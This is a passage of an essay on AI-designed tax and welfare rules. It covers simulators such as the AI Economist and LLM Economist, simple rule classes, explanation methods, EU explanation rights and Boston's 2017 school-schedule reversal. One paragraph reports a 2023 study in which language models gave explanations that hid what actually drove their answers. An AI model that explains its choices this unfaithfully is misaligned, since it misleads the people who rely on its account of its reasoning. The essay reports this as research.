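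When one player started with more coins than the others, the second designer paid out mainly to the three poorer players and neglected the richer one. In games with real people, the richer players quickly stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. The rule trained on imitations of people won 57.2% of all votes, even though the second designer's rule favored three of the four voters. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the two rules did about equally well. The assumption of self-interest therefore hurt the second rule when players started with unequal amounts, which is also when a redistribution rule matters most.

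Zheng and colleagues argue that the AI Economist can model workers as rational because taxes involve high stakes and recur every year, which gives people good reason to learn the best response. Players in Koster's game had several rounds to learn and played for small amounts of real money. Models that imitate people have limits too. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that both kinds of agent model can perform poorly outside the conditions that produced their data. A new tax creates new conditions, and models that imitate past behaviour fail to predict sudden shifts in what a whole group does, such as the rapid spread of telephones once enough people had one.

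### What taxes the AI Economist chose

Tacchetti and colleagues use the AI Economist to illustrate how unrealistic simulated people can lead to implausible policies. They say that its tax rates were above 50% at all incomes and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes. Neither version of the original work describes its main result this way. (One coin stands for $1,000.)

| Source | Where the AI-designed rates were high | Where they were low |
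|---|---|---|
| Tacchetti and colleagues, 2025 | Everywhere, especially on low incomes | Nowhere |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2020 | Above 510 coins | 160 to 510 coins, with a mixture below 160 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2022 | 39 to 160 coins | 9 to 39 and 160 to 510 coins |

The review may be describing one of the other settings the team tried. The 2022 version has twelve settings (six maps with two objectives each), and the best taxes varied a lot between them. By the team's measure, tax schedules from different settings were typically almost four times as far apart as those from repeated runs in the same setting.

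A seemingly neutral detail, such as where workers start on a simulator's map, can change the taxes an AI designs. In some maps, water divides ten workers into two groups, and only one side has both wood and stone. The AI-designed tax rate was lower on incomes between 204 and 510 coins than on incomes below 84 when the two most skilled workers started on the side with both resources, and higher when they started on the other side. The objective was equality times productivity in both cases. With four workers on the main map, by contrast, switching from that objective to inverse-income weights changed the taxes little.

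Zheng and colleagues regard this variation as evidence that their method adapts well to different economies, which seems fair. But a government that used the method would need to know which map its country resembles.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers have some evidence on how faithfully language models represent real populations, though little of it concerns tax. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulated versions of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. These matched the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Versions built only from demographic details or a short self-description scored about 70% on the same measure. The simulated workers in the LLM Economist are closer to the second kind, and none of them corresponds to a real person.

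Short descriptions may also exaggerate political differences. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave language models different identities and asked whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. On critical decisions, identity changed the models' answers more than it changes people's. Political identity had the largest effect. If the same happens with taxes, the LLM Economist's founder and teacher will disagree more than real founders and teachers do, and its planner will be compromising between exaggerated views.

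*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how models and people allocate scarce organs. The models can look well aligned with people in clear cases but still differ sharply from them in contested ones, and most questions about tax are contested. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), also about healthcare, cites research in which models' stated moral positions differ from their later decisions. The LLM Economist relies on both statements and decisions, since its workers report whether they are satisfied and separately choose their hours.

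It also matters whose model it is. Engel reports an experiment, run with two colleagues, on versions of Gemini, Mistral, Llama and Claude. The models faced three dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five:

- In the first, an observer can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley. All four models intervened more often than people did.
- In the second, the observer has to push someone off a bridge to stop the trolley. Claude was very reluctant, while the other three were quite willing.
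- In the third, a medical triage case, the models divided in the same way.

The researchers then told the models to follow moral duties, to follow utilitarian principles or to balance the two. Gemini's answers changed readily, Mistral's changed somewhat and Llama's hardly changed. It was hard to get Claude to accept utilitarian grounds as a justification for a decision. Engel concludes that legislators shouldn't expect a language model to be morally neutral when they use it to prepare rules.

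Findings about trolley problems may not apply to tax policy, and newer models may behave differently. Language models do seem to follow a clearly stated economic objective. When Mi and colleagues replaced GDP with social welfare in their planner's instructions, it chose very different taxes. Unstated judgments are a harder problem. The LLM Economist's prompts don't specify exactly how much tax a retail clerk should tolerate, so the answer depends partly on which company trained the model.

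### Inductive risk

Choosing a penalty for dissatisfaction is more obviously a moral decision than choosing an elasticity, but both involve values on the view that the philosopher Richard Rudner defended in 1953. He argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want more evidence that a drug isn't toxic than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty.

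Heather Douglas developed the argument in 2000, using the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in this way. She applied it to choices made in the middle of research, such as how to classify borderline tumours in rats exposed to dioxin. Building a simulator involves many such choices.

Suppose a modeller has to enter one number for the elasticity of top incomes, and the evidence doesn't settle whether it is 0.25 or 0.5. With a at 1.5 and no weight on top earners, the designer will recommend a top rate of about 73% if the modeller enters 0.25 and 57% if they enter 0.5. The table shows how much each rate would raise from top earners, as a share of the most that any rate could raise.

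| Top rate | If the elasticity is 0.25 | If the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 93% | 100% |
| 65% | 98% | 98% |
| 73% | 100% | 90% |

If the modeller enters 0.5 and the truth is 0.25, the government loses 7% of the revenue it could have had, but top earners keep more. If the modeller enters 0.25 and the truth is 0.5, the government loses 10% and top earners are worse off too. Someone who cares only about revenue might consider these mistakes about equally bad, but anyone who gives top earners some weight should worry more about the second. These two people therefore have reason to enter different numbers even though they have the same evidence.

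The standard reply comes from Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. More recently, Gregor Betz has argued that scientists can qualify their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. The table shows how this might work. It contains no recommendation, and a legislature could use it to choose 65%, which loses only 2% of the revenue in either case.

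Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that a probability is itself a claim, and that a scientist has to decide when the evidence for it is good enough. This doesn't seem a very serious problem for a single number such as an elasticity, because a legislature often needs only a rough range. It is much more serious for a whole simulator. Twenty yes-or-no choices give over a million possible versions, and in 2022 a single training run of the AI Economist used a billion samples. Modellers can test only a few versions, so they have to judge which assumptions matter enough to vary. Probabilities also don't help with questions that aren't factual, such as how many units of welfare to deduct for resentment.

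Modellers still should not choose a number because it produces the tax they want, for example by entering 0.25 to get 73%. Douglas holds that values may affect how much evidence we ask for, but can't replace evidence.

### Making the assumptions visible

Zheng and colleagues released their code and urged that any policy based on such simulations use code that others can inspect. The LLM Economist's code is also public, and the team logs every action of the simulated people for outside audit. This helps experts, but few legislators would work out from the code that people without earnings have no defined weight. They would need a plain-language list of who is missing, what counts as harm and where the revenue goes, with the reasons for each choice and the name of whoever made it. If a language model wrote the biographies or set the penalty, a person should have to approve and defend the result.

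A sensitivity table then shows how changing these choices affects the results. For the LLM Economist, a good first test would be to halve, double and remove the penalty, and see whether the planner still recommends the same taxes. If it doesn't, the recommendation depends on a judgment about how much resentment should count, which legislators can debate without knowing machine learning.

Sensitivity tables only cover alternatives that the modellers have thought of, which is a reason to commission rival simulators from people who disagree with them. Koster and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they trained AI designers on two kinds of simulated player and let real people choose between the results. By contrast, the Dutch forecasting institute CPB applies its own methods to the tax plans of every party that chooses to submit them. This makes the plans easy to compare, but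 any mistaken assumption in the institute's methods affects every assessment.

Comparing rival simulators is much less useful if they share the assumptions in dispute. The AI Economist and the LLM Economist use very different simulated people, but both hold skills fixed and return all revenue as equal cash payments. If a tax came out too high in both, we would learn nothing about whether it would be worth paying for better schools.

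## Restricting AI designers to simple rules

A legislature that can't check a simulator can still limit which rules an AI policy designer may propose. For example, it could require an income tax with two rates or a benefit that depends only on age and income. The designer might find a better rule without such limits, but people can read a simple rule, work out what they will owe and argue about it before it becomes law.

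### The price of simplicity

Let R be a rule class and W(R) the highest welfare that any rule in R achieves. If R* contains every rule the government could carry out, then

price of simplicity of R = W(R*) − W(R)

The price can't be negative, because R* includes everything in R.

Suppose three equally large groups have ideal tax rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, where a group's ideal rate is the one the government's objective would set for that group alone. Each group's loss is the square of the gap between its ideal and actual rates.

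| Rates for low, middle and high incomes | Loss, low | Loss, middle | Loss, high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 800 |
| 30, 30, 60 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 20, 50, 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best flat tax loses 800. Adding one bracket recovers three quarters of that, and adding a second recovers the rest. Two ways of using the first extra bracket give the same total, so the objective doesn't settle which to use, and somebody has to decide whether the poorest group pays 30% or 20%. The middle group would prefer the flat tax to either.

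Tax brackets only partly restrict the AI Economist to simple rules. The schedule in any one period was simple, but the network used a complex rule to change it between periods. Gasztowtt and colleagues' test with constant inputs suggests that a fixed schedule might have worked as well in that setting.

### Decision trees

Economists also use simple rules to decide who gets a place on a programme. A decision tree of depth one sorts people by a single yes-or-no question, and with a tree of depth two each person answers two. In *Efficient Policy Learning*, Athey and Wager (2017) developed a method for finding a good tree from data on past participants. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) explains that the method doesn't require a randomized trial with known odds of getting a place. In *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018) extended the approach to choices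 among several programmes.

In this method, someone first specifies the class of permitted rules. With data on n people, the rule that the method finds falls short of the best rule in the class by an amount on the order of

√(V / n)

where V measures how complex the class is. (V is the largest number of people whom rules in the class can sort into "yes" and "no" in every possible way.) If a government makes the class four times as complex, it needs four times as much data to keep the same guarantee.

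The total shortfall is therefore the loss from allowing only simple rules plus the error from limited data. A tighter restriction increases the loss but reduces the error, so a restricted designer can find a better rule than an unrestricted one.

Athey and Wager tested this on GAIN, a Californian programme that offered welfare recipients education and help finding work. They had data on 19,170 people, whose incomes researchers had followed for nine years. To score a rule, they took each person's estimated gain in quarterly income minus the cost of a place, then added this amount if the rule admitted the person and subtracted it if the rule didn't.

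| Rule | Score, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|
| Tree with one question | 0.065 |
| Tree with two questions | 0.098 |
| No restriction | 0.095 |

Each score has a standard error of 0.026, so the second question probably helped, and any loss from stopping at two questions was too small to detect.

The one-question tree admitted people who had finished high school. When Athey and Wager repeated the search ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, six searches produced this rule and four produced a rule that admitted people with children. Both rules are easy to understand, but which one the search produced depended partly on chance. The two-question tree was more stable. It applied the high-school test to people who had been in paid work three quarters before the trial, and the test about children to everyone else.

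*From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (2024) uses Swiss data to compare decision trees with an unrestricted method that gives each unemployed person the programme with the best predicted result. When places were unlimited, both methods did well by sending most people to the same programme. A simple rule loses little if one programme is best for nearly everybody, although in practice that programme might not have room.

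### Readable weights in a pandemic policy

The AI Economist team later applied its method to Covid-19. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) simulated the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. In the simulation, each state picks one of ten levels of restriction on public life, and the federal government decides how much money to send to citizens.

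The team used log-linear rules. For each level of restriction, a state's rule adds up a weighted list of inputs, such as infections, vaccinations and unemployment, plus a constant for that state. The probability of choosing level j is then

P(j) = exp(score of j) / (sum of exp(score) over all ten levels)

All states share the same weights, so the main part of the rule fits in one table. The table shows that more infections push a state towards tighter restrictions, and more vaccinations push it towards looser ones. Surprisingly, the passage of time also strongly favours looser restrictions, regardless of how the virus is spreading. Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner might remove that input, a change that a readable rule makes possible. They also limited each state to changing its restrictions at most once every 28 days.

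The rule is still not fully predictable, because it gives only the odds of each level. Two states with the same constants and the same infections could impose different restrictions by chance. A government could avoid this by always using the most likely level, but that would be a different rule, and someone would need to test it.

To compare the AI-designed policies with the real ones, the team needed to know how much each government cared about health relative to the economy. It used the objective

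F = α × H + (1 − α) × E

where H is a health index based on deaths, E is an economic index and α is the priority on health. The team inferred α from what governments had done:

1. It ran the simulator with the real restrictions, with the loosest possible ones and with the tightest.
2. It scaled the indices so that the loosest policy gives H = 0 and E = 1, and the tightest gives H = 1 and E = 0.
3. It assumed that the best available combinations lie on the curve E = (1 − H)^x, and chose x so that the curve passes through the real outcome.
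4. It picked the α for which the real outcome is the best point on the curve.

The last step gives α / (1 − α) = x × (1 − H)^(x − 1). For instance, if a state's real policy gave H = 0.5 and E = 0.8, x would be about 0.32 and α about 0.34.

This method assumes that every government did as well as its priorities allowed, so it can't distinguish a governor who cared little about deaths from one who cared a lot but made mistakes. Yet the AI-designed policies scored 4.7% higher than the real ones on the inferred federal objective, and higher for 33 of the 51 state-level governments. If the simulator is right, the real policies were probably not the best available, so the inferred priorities may be wrong. Trott and colleagues say that any real use should start by specifying the priorities instead of inferring them afterwards.

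The size of the payments depends heavily on the choice of α. With the inferred priorities, the AI-designed federal policy paid out $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality. When the team quadrupled the federal government's ratio of health to economic priority, the payments rose to $4.4 trillion.

The 4.7% figure also benefits from hindsight, because the team fitted the simulator to data from all of 2020 and then applied the policies from March of that year. The team didn't report how well an unrestricted network would have done, so the study shows that a readable rule can score well, but not how much performance is lost by requiring one.

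### A rule on one chart, and a simple copy

In Democratic AI, Koster and colleagues kept the rule simple by giving the designer no memory of earlier rounds. This also protects privacy, since the designer can't build a record of anyone's behaviour. The network's structure ensures that the designer treats players with the same coins and contributions alike.

The team could then draw the rule as a coloured chart, with the richer player's contribution on one axis and the poorer players' on the other. The chart is slightly simpler than the rule because it averages over the three poorer players. A poorer player who gave all four of their coins while the other two gave nothing couldn't read their own payout from it.

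More players called the rule transparent or predictable than said so of its rival, even when the rival split the fund equally, which is about as predictable as a rule can be. Players who preferred a referee also tended to rate it better on nearly every other question, so they may just have been rating their favourite highly on everything. Either way, a government shouldn't rely on satisfaction surveys to find out whether people understand a rule.

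Tacchetti and colleagues say that denying the designer memory deliberately limits its power, and suggest that there may be a fundamental trade-off between power and transparency. One way to reduce this trade-off is to let a powerful designer search freely and then write a simple rule that does roughly the same thing. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) did this for the shared-pool game described earlier, as they report in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*. They gave the AI manager false information about the size of the pool and found that it became harsher when the pool seemed low. They then tested many versions of their hand-written formula on simulated players to decide how late it should move from proportional to equal shares, and kept the version that earned the most.

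The simple rule reduced real players' total earnings by little or nothing and spread the money more evenly, so someone who cares about equality might say that it involved no sacrifice.

The simple rule only roughly copies the network, but this doesn't matter if the government enacts the rule itself, because people are then governed by a formula they can read. It would matter if the government kept using the network to make decisions and published the formula as a description of it, because the two would sometimes give different results.

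### Measured prices in economics

Economists compared simple rules with the best possible ones before AI policy designers existed. Farhi and Werning (2013), in *Insurance and Taxation over the Life Cycle*, studied taxes on people whose earnings change unpredictably during their careers. In their model, the best tax a government could achieve depends on a person's whole earnings history, which would be very hard to explain to a taxpayer. In their simulations, the average tax on labour under this system rises from 0% to 37% over 40 years of work, while the average tax on savings falls from 12% to 0%.

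They compared this with taxes that ignore a person's history and found that linear taxes that vary only with age capture a sizable fraction of the gains. A taxpayer could look up such a rate in a table with one row for each age. But in a model where people can choose when to retire, age-dependent taxes may do much less well unless pensions also change with the age of retirement.

In 2007, Stephanie Schmitt-Grohé and Martín Uribe found that restricting monetary and fiscal policy to simple rules reduced welfare even less. In their rules, the central bank sets interest rates according to inflation and output, and the government sets taxes according to its debts. The best rules of this kind produced almost exactly the same welfare as the best policy of any kind. How strongly interest rates responded to inflation hardly mattered, as long as the response was strong enough to keep the economy stable.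 But rules that also raised interest rates when output rose could do significant harm, so a government limited to simple rules could still choose a bad one.

All these estimates of the loss from using a simple rule unfairly favor the unrestricted rule, because the economist finds the best rule for a particular model and then tests it in the same model. If the model is wrong, a complicated rule may be fitted to features that the real economy doesn't have. The true loss from simplicity could then be smaller than estimated, or the simple rule could even be better.

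### The case from publicity

The legitimacy argument for simple rules is based on publicity, so it holds even if they aren't cheap. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls required principles of justice to be public, so that everyone knows and accepts them, and knows that others do too. He also described institutions as public systems of rules, in which people know what the rules demand of them and of one another. In 1998, the philosopher Andrew Williams interpreted publicity more specifically, as requiring that people can know that a rule applies, what it requires in particular cases and how far others comply.

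Citizens should be able to know an AI-designed tax rule, predict what it will do and debate it. If the rule were a neural network, a government could publish it and provide an online calculator for people to work out what they would owe. People could then predict their own tax fairly well, but they would know little about why a neighbour pays less.

A tax set by a neural network is much harder to debate than a schedule of rates. A legislator who dislikes a schedule of 30, 30 and 60 percent can propose 28, 30 and 62, and everyone can see who would gain and lose. Nobody could sensibly propose changing one of the thousands of numbers inside a network, because nobody knows what that would do. Legislators could change the objective and run the search again, but they would be voting for a tax they hadn't seen.

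Many existing tax codes are too long for most citizens to read, but a newspaper or an opposition party can still pick out a single provision and attack it. Critics can do the same with a simple AI-designed rule but mostly not with a neural network, which is a reason to hold AI-designed taxes to a higher standard of readability than existing codes.

### Hidden reasons

A short rule can be easy to understand without showing why it was chosen. The rule "admit high-school graduates" came from estimates of who would gain most, and with slightly different data it might have favoured parents. Someone who sees only the rule might take it for a judgment that graduates deserve help more. Similarly, the table of weights in the pandemic study shows how restrictions respond to infections but not the value of α that produced those weights.

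I think this objection shows that a readable rule is not enough. Rawls's condition covers the principles behind institutions as well as their rules, so a government would also have to publish the objective, the main assumptions and the rival rules that did nearly as well. But the objection doesn't support complex rules, since the reasons behind those can be hidden too. When people ask for the reasons behind a simple rule, they at least know what the rule does.

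### Unlike cases

Crude rules also treat different cases the same way. A designer without memory can't tell a player who never contributes from one who made a single mistake. In the tax example, people with ideal rates of 20% and 40% both pay 30%.

A low average loss can conceal a large loss for a few people. Suppose that 1% of taxpayers have such high medical costs that their ideal tax rate is zero, while everyone else's is 40%. A flat tax of 40% then has a loss of 1,600 for each person in the small group but an average loss of only 16. An exception for medical costs would fix this and make the rule one line longer. The government should therefore publish the loss for each group as well as the total, and make exceptions where the loss is concentrated.

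Deciding which cases are alike is partly a moral question. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) give the example of a designer that sends all unemployed women to vocational training and all unemployed men to computer courses because each group gains more that way. A government might still want both groups to have equal access. Removing gender from the data doesn't ensure equal access if other inputs are correlated with gender, so the team adjusted those inputs before searching for a decision tree.

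In Bearth and colleagues' Swiss data, adjusting for fairness between groups lowered expected employment only slightly, but it created winners and losers, mostly among people with a weaker attachment to the labour market. The adjustment also makes a rule harder to read, so the researchers needed an extra step to express the adjusted tree in terms of the original inputs.

### Gaming the thresholds

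If people know exactly where a threshold is, they can arrange their affairs around it. Suppose a benefit pays $2,000 to anyone who earns less than $20,000. Someone earning $21,000 could cut their earnings to $19,999 and end up $999 better off. Some taxpayers appear to respond in this way at points where tax incentives change. Saez found in 2010 that the incomes reported by self-employed Americans cluster where a tax credit for low earners reaches its maximum, whereas those of wage earners showed little clustering.

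A small addition to the rule can remove the cliff. The benefit could fall by 20 cents for each dollar earned between $20,000 and $30,000, so nobody loses money by earning more. But people in that range would keep less of each extra dollar. An AI policy designer can help find the best compromise if its simulated people also try to game the rules. In the AI Economist, simulated workers learned to shift income from one tax year to another.

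Keeping a rule obscure is a poor defence against gaming. Wealthy taxpayers can pay advisers to find the weak points in a complicated rule, which poorer taxpayers can't afford to do. Gaming is also easier to detect under a simple rule, because officials know where to look.

Sometimes a designer wants people to respond to a threshold. Under the Democratic AI rule, a player who raises their contribution to just over half their coins in order to get paid is doing what the rule encourages.

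### Who should choose the rule class

In practice, researchers have usually chosen the rule class. Athey and Wager leave it to "the practitioner", who might be an official or a company's analyst. For a tax, an elected legislature should choose, since the rule class determines which differences between people the tax can depend on. For example, a search cannot produce the age-dependent taxes that Farhi and Werning studied unless age is a permitted input, and it may produce a tax that the constitution forbids if race is permitted.

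The legislature could make the choice in two stages. Before the search, it would decide which inputs the rule may use and how often rates may change. If it decided after seeing the results, the majority could pick the inputs that favoured its own voters. After the search, officials would present the best rule for each number of rates from one to three, along with the loss for each group, like the table at the start of this section. Legislators could then decide whether another bracket is worth having.

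A government can test whether people understand a proposed rule. For a new tax, it could give a random sample of taxpayers a one-page description and ask them to work out what they and a neighbour on a different income would owe. If most got it wrong, the legislature would have good grounds to ask for a simpler rule.

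## Explaining and contesting a learned rule

People who can work out what they owe under an AI-designed tax may still not know why the government chose it or how to get it changed. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar says that explaining something means giving an audience the information it needs for a justified understanding, which depends on what the audience wants to do. Someone who wants to copy a Lego castle needs to know how the builder put it together, but not why. Citizens facing a new tax may want to plan around it, check a bill, judge the government's choice or campaign against the tax, and each requires different evidence.

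| What a citizen may ask | What answers the question | What technical explanation methods add |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule say? | The rule itself, in a form people can read | A rough copy, if the rule is a neural network |
| What does it do to me? | A worked case with my own figures | Which facts about me mattered, or what change would alter the result |
| Why this rule and not another? | The objective, and the rejected options with their scores | Very little |
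| Who can change it? | A named office with the power to do so | Nothing |

### What technical methods can explain

If the rule is a short schedule of rates, people can read it and apply it to a case with simple arithmetic. With a rate of 20% up to $40,000 and 45% above that, someone earning $50,000 owes $12,500. Technical methods for explaining the rule matter when it is a neural network.

One approach is to train a simpler model to imitate the network and show people that model instead. Pamuk points out in *Beyond Transparency* that nobody can guarantee a good enough imitation, and that whoever builds it decides which parts to copy closely.

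Another popular method, SHAP, divides a result among the inputs that produced it. Suppose a network adds $6,000 to the tax of people who are both self-employed and over 50, and nothing to anyone else's. If a self-employed 55-year-old is compared with a younger person who isn't self-employed, SHAP would attribute $3,000 each to self-employment and age. The 55-year-old might conclude that taking a salaried job would save $3,000, when it would save $6,000.

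A counterfactual explanation avoids this mistake because it states what the person would have to change to get a different result. Pamuk accepts that this helps people get what they want, but sees a drawback. The taxpayer learns that a salaried job would save $6,000, without learning whether the surcharge makes sense. There are usually several possible counterfactuals, so whoever picks one to show gains some power over how the taxpayer lives. The format also suggests that the problem is the taxpayer rather than the rule.

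These methods all take the rule as given. Pamuk distinguishes five things a government might have to justify: the result in one case, the decision rule, the choice of what to optimize, how well training achieved that goal, and the effects on society. Technical methods deal mainly with the first two. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on justifying the other three in language the public can follow, and calls this system-level justification. For an AI-designed tax, a minister would defend the welfare weights and who gains and who loses from the tax.

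### Reasons composed after the fact

In the earlier example of three income groups, two schedules tied for the best result, one charging the poorest group 30% and the other 20%. If a government enacted the first and a poor taxpayer asked why they don't pay 20%, the true answer would be that the two schedules scored equally well on the objective and somebody picked one. But it's easy to come up with a better-sounding answer, and a language model could write ten in a minute, such as that everyone below a high income should contribute at the same rate.

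Asking the AI policy designer for its reasons may not help, even when it is a language model that can answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models often wrongly chose A on the next question, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may explain their choices more accurately, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence of what produced a choice.

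People can also come up with reasons for a rule after it has been learned. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that the Democratic AI rule's overpayment of generous players sped up learning, and they may well be right. However, the AI designer kept the overpayment because it won simulated votes, and faster learning is a hypothesis about why it won them.

Lazar argues that institutions can explain their decisions without anyone examining an official's mind, by showing the procedure they followed, the evidence they used, the rationale they gave at the time and who authorized the decision. This is a reply to critics who think it unfair to demand explanations from AI when human officials also rationalize. An AI-designed tax can be explained this way only if somebody recorded, before it was adopted, the objective, the rival rules and who chose between rules that scored almost the same. Critics of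 the tax could then check a minister's stated reason against that record. If the minister says the tax protects carers, but neither the objective nor the simulator included caring, that cannot be why the search selected it.

Legislators can have good reasons for supporting a tax even if those reasons played no part in the search that produced it, and they are entitled to give them. But it is deceptive to claim that the tax was originally chosen for those reasons.

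### A wrong decision and a wrong rule

A plumber who gets a tax bill might object that the tax office counted an invoice twice, or that the tax on plumbers is too high. An official can settle the first complaint by checking the invoices, without changing anyone else's tax. The second complaint is about the rule, so accepting it would change every plumber's tax, and other people might have to pay more to make up the difference.

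Many apparent mistakes in individual cases come from the rule itself. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Lazar discusses, an automated system sent out thousands of demands to repay benefits. It divided each person's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no work. Each recipient could dispute their own debt, but correcting debts one at a time left the averaging in place for everyone who didn't complain. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averages alone could not establish a debt.

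Conversely, the public can reject a rule that officials apply exactly as intended. When the pandemic stopped British school exams in 2020, the government used an algorithm to set A-level grades from each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their students. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk notes that the algorithm was properly authorized and broke no law. A strong student at a school with weak past results had little to gain from checking the data, because the grade could be unfair even if the data were correct. Officials explained that they had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to earlier years. This explanation let people connect the unfairness to officials' decisions, and protests followed. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil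 servant at the education department both lost their posts.

Courts have long treated these two kinds of complaint differently. In 1915 the US Supreme Court considered an order that raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. A property owner complained of having had no chance to be heard. The court held that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give everyone a direct voice, and that their protection is their power over those who make the rule. Leaving such complaints to voters is reasonable if they can see what the rule-makers did, but it works less well when nobody outside the ministry knows the rule's objective or the alternatives.

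### What European law lets people ask

Europe's rights to explanation mostly follow the same division. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When such a decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. A national law can also authorize automated decisions if it contains suitable safeguards, and a tax office would probably rely on such a law. Article 15 lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision.

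In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what that information has to include. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that the customer's credit score was actually good. A press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sets out the main points:

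- The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.
- A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't simply exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

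The word "actually" helps guard against invented reasons, because a plausible account of some other procedure would not satisfy the ruling. If an agency's software paid out a benefit under an AI-designed formula, claimants could learn that it had recorded one child instead of two, and get the payment corrected. They could also learn how much the formula pays per child. But the ruling gives them no right to find out why it pays that much, or which other formulas the government rejected. The search for a formula may not have used their personal data, since it ran on simulated people.

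Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organizations that use such systems, explains that this right, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, also covers decisions in which a human took part.

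The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act has formally existed since August 2026, but it is doubtful whether anyone can successfully invoke it before December 2027. A law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed much of the Act because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Under the amended Article 113, the requirements for the relevant high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The law did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, but it did postpone the provision that classifies systems as high-risk and the duty of developers to give users the information they would need for an explanation. For systems already on the market and intended for public authorities, the deadline is August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and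 a Frozen Problem* (2026) concludes that the postponement mainly gave the EU more time.

The July 2026 law doesn't amend the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 separately, in another part of the same package.

Even when Article 86 is fully in effect, it will cover only decisions about individuals. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess whether a person qualifies for public benefits, but not systems that search for a benefit formula. Anyone who wants to challenge the formula has to use the legislature, public consultation or judicial review of legislation.

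### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's public schools tried to introduce a computer-optimized schedule, and families challenged the schedule itself. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had won a competition to improve the district's bus routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the team's algorithm cut the bus fleet by 7% that summer. The district then used the team's work to choose new school start times.

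Officials wanted teenagers to start school later, because research links later starts to better sleep and results. They also wanted fewer young children to finish after 4 p.m., lower transport costs and a fairer distribution of early starts. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), the share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27% to over 94%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. would fall from 33% to 15%. The plan changed the times of 84% of the city's 125 public schools. The School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, approved it on 6 December.

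The losers were mostly families with young children. Letting teenagers start later without spending more on buses meant moving elementary schools earlier, some to 7:15 a.m. Jamaica Plain News named three schools in one neighbourhood that would have started at least two hours earlier. Parents would have had to pay for more after-school care or work less. The district's headline figures counted students on either side of a cutoff such as 8 a.m. or 4 p.m., so they didn't show how much any family's schedule would change.

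GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) reports the superintendent's argument that the existing schedule favoured white children. Among elementary students, 10% of white children started before 8 a.m., compared with 31% of Black and 27% of Latino children. Under the plan, just under half of each group would have started that early. This would have nearly closed the gap, but if early starts are bad for young children, it would have done so by making all three groups worse off, white children most of all.

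Families had few formal ways to object, so they protested. A petition gathered more than 5,300 signatures within five days of the vote, according to adamg (2017), *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse*. Parents shouted down the superintendent at a public meeting, and some protested at a Christmas-tree lighting. On the website of the parents' group QUEST, one parent complained, "Your algorithm does not value our kids". This complaint was about the algorithm's objective, so checking its calculations could not have answered it.

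On 22 December the superintendent withdrew the plan. The letter to families, quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), said that the shifts had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The superintendent still maintained that the new times would have improved academic results. A newspaper opinion piece shared by QUEST, *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017), put the responsibility on the officials who had set the goals.

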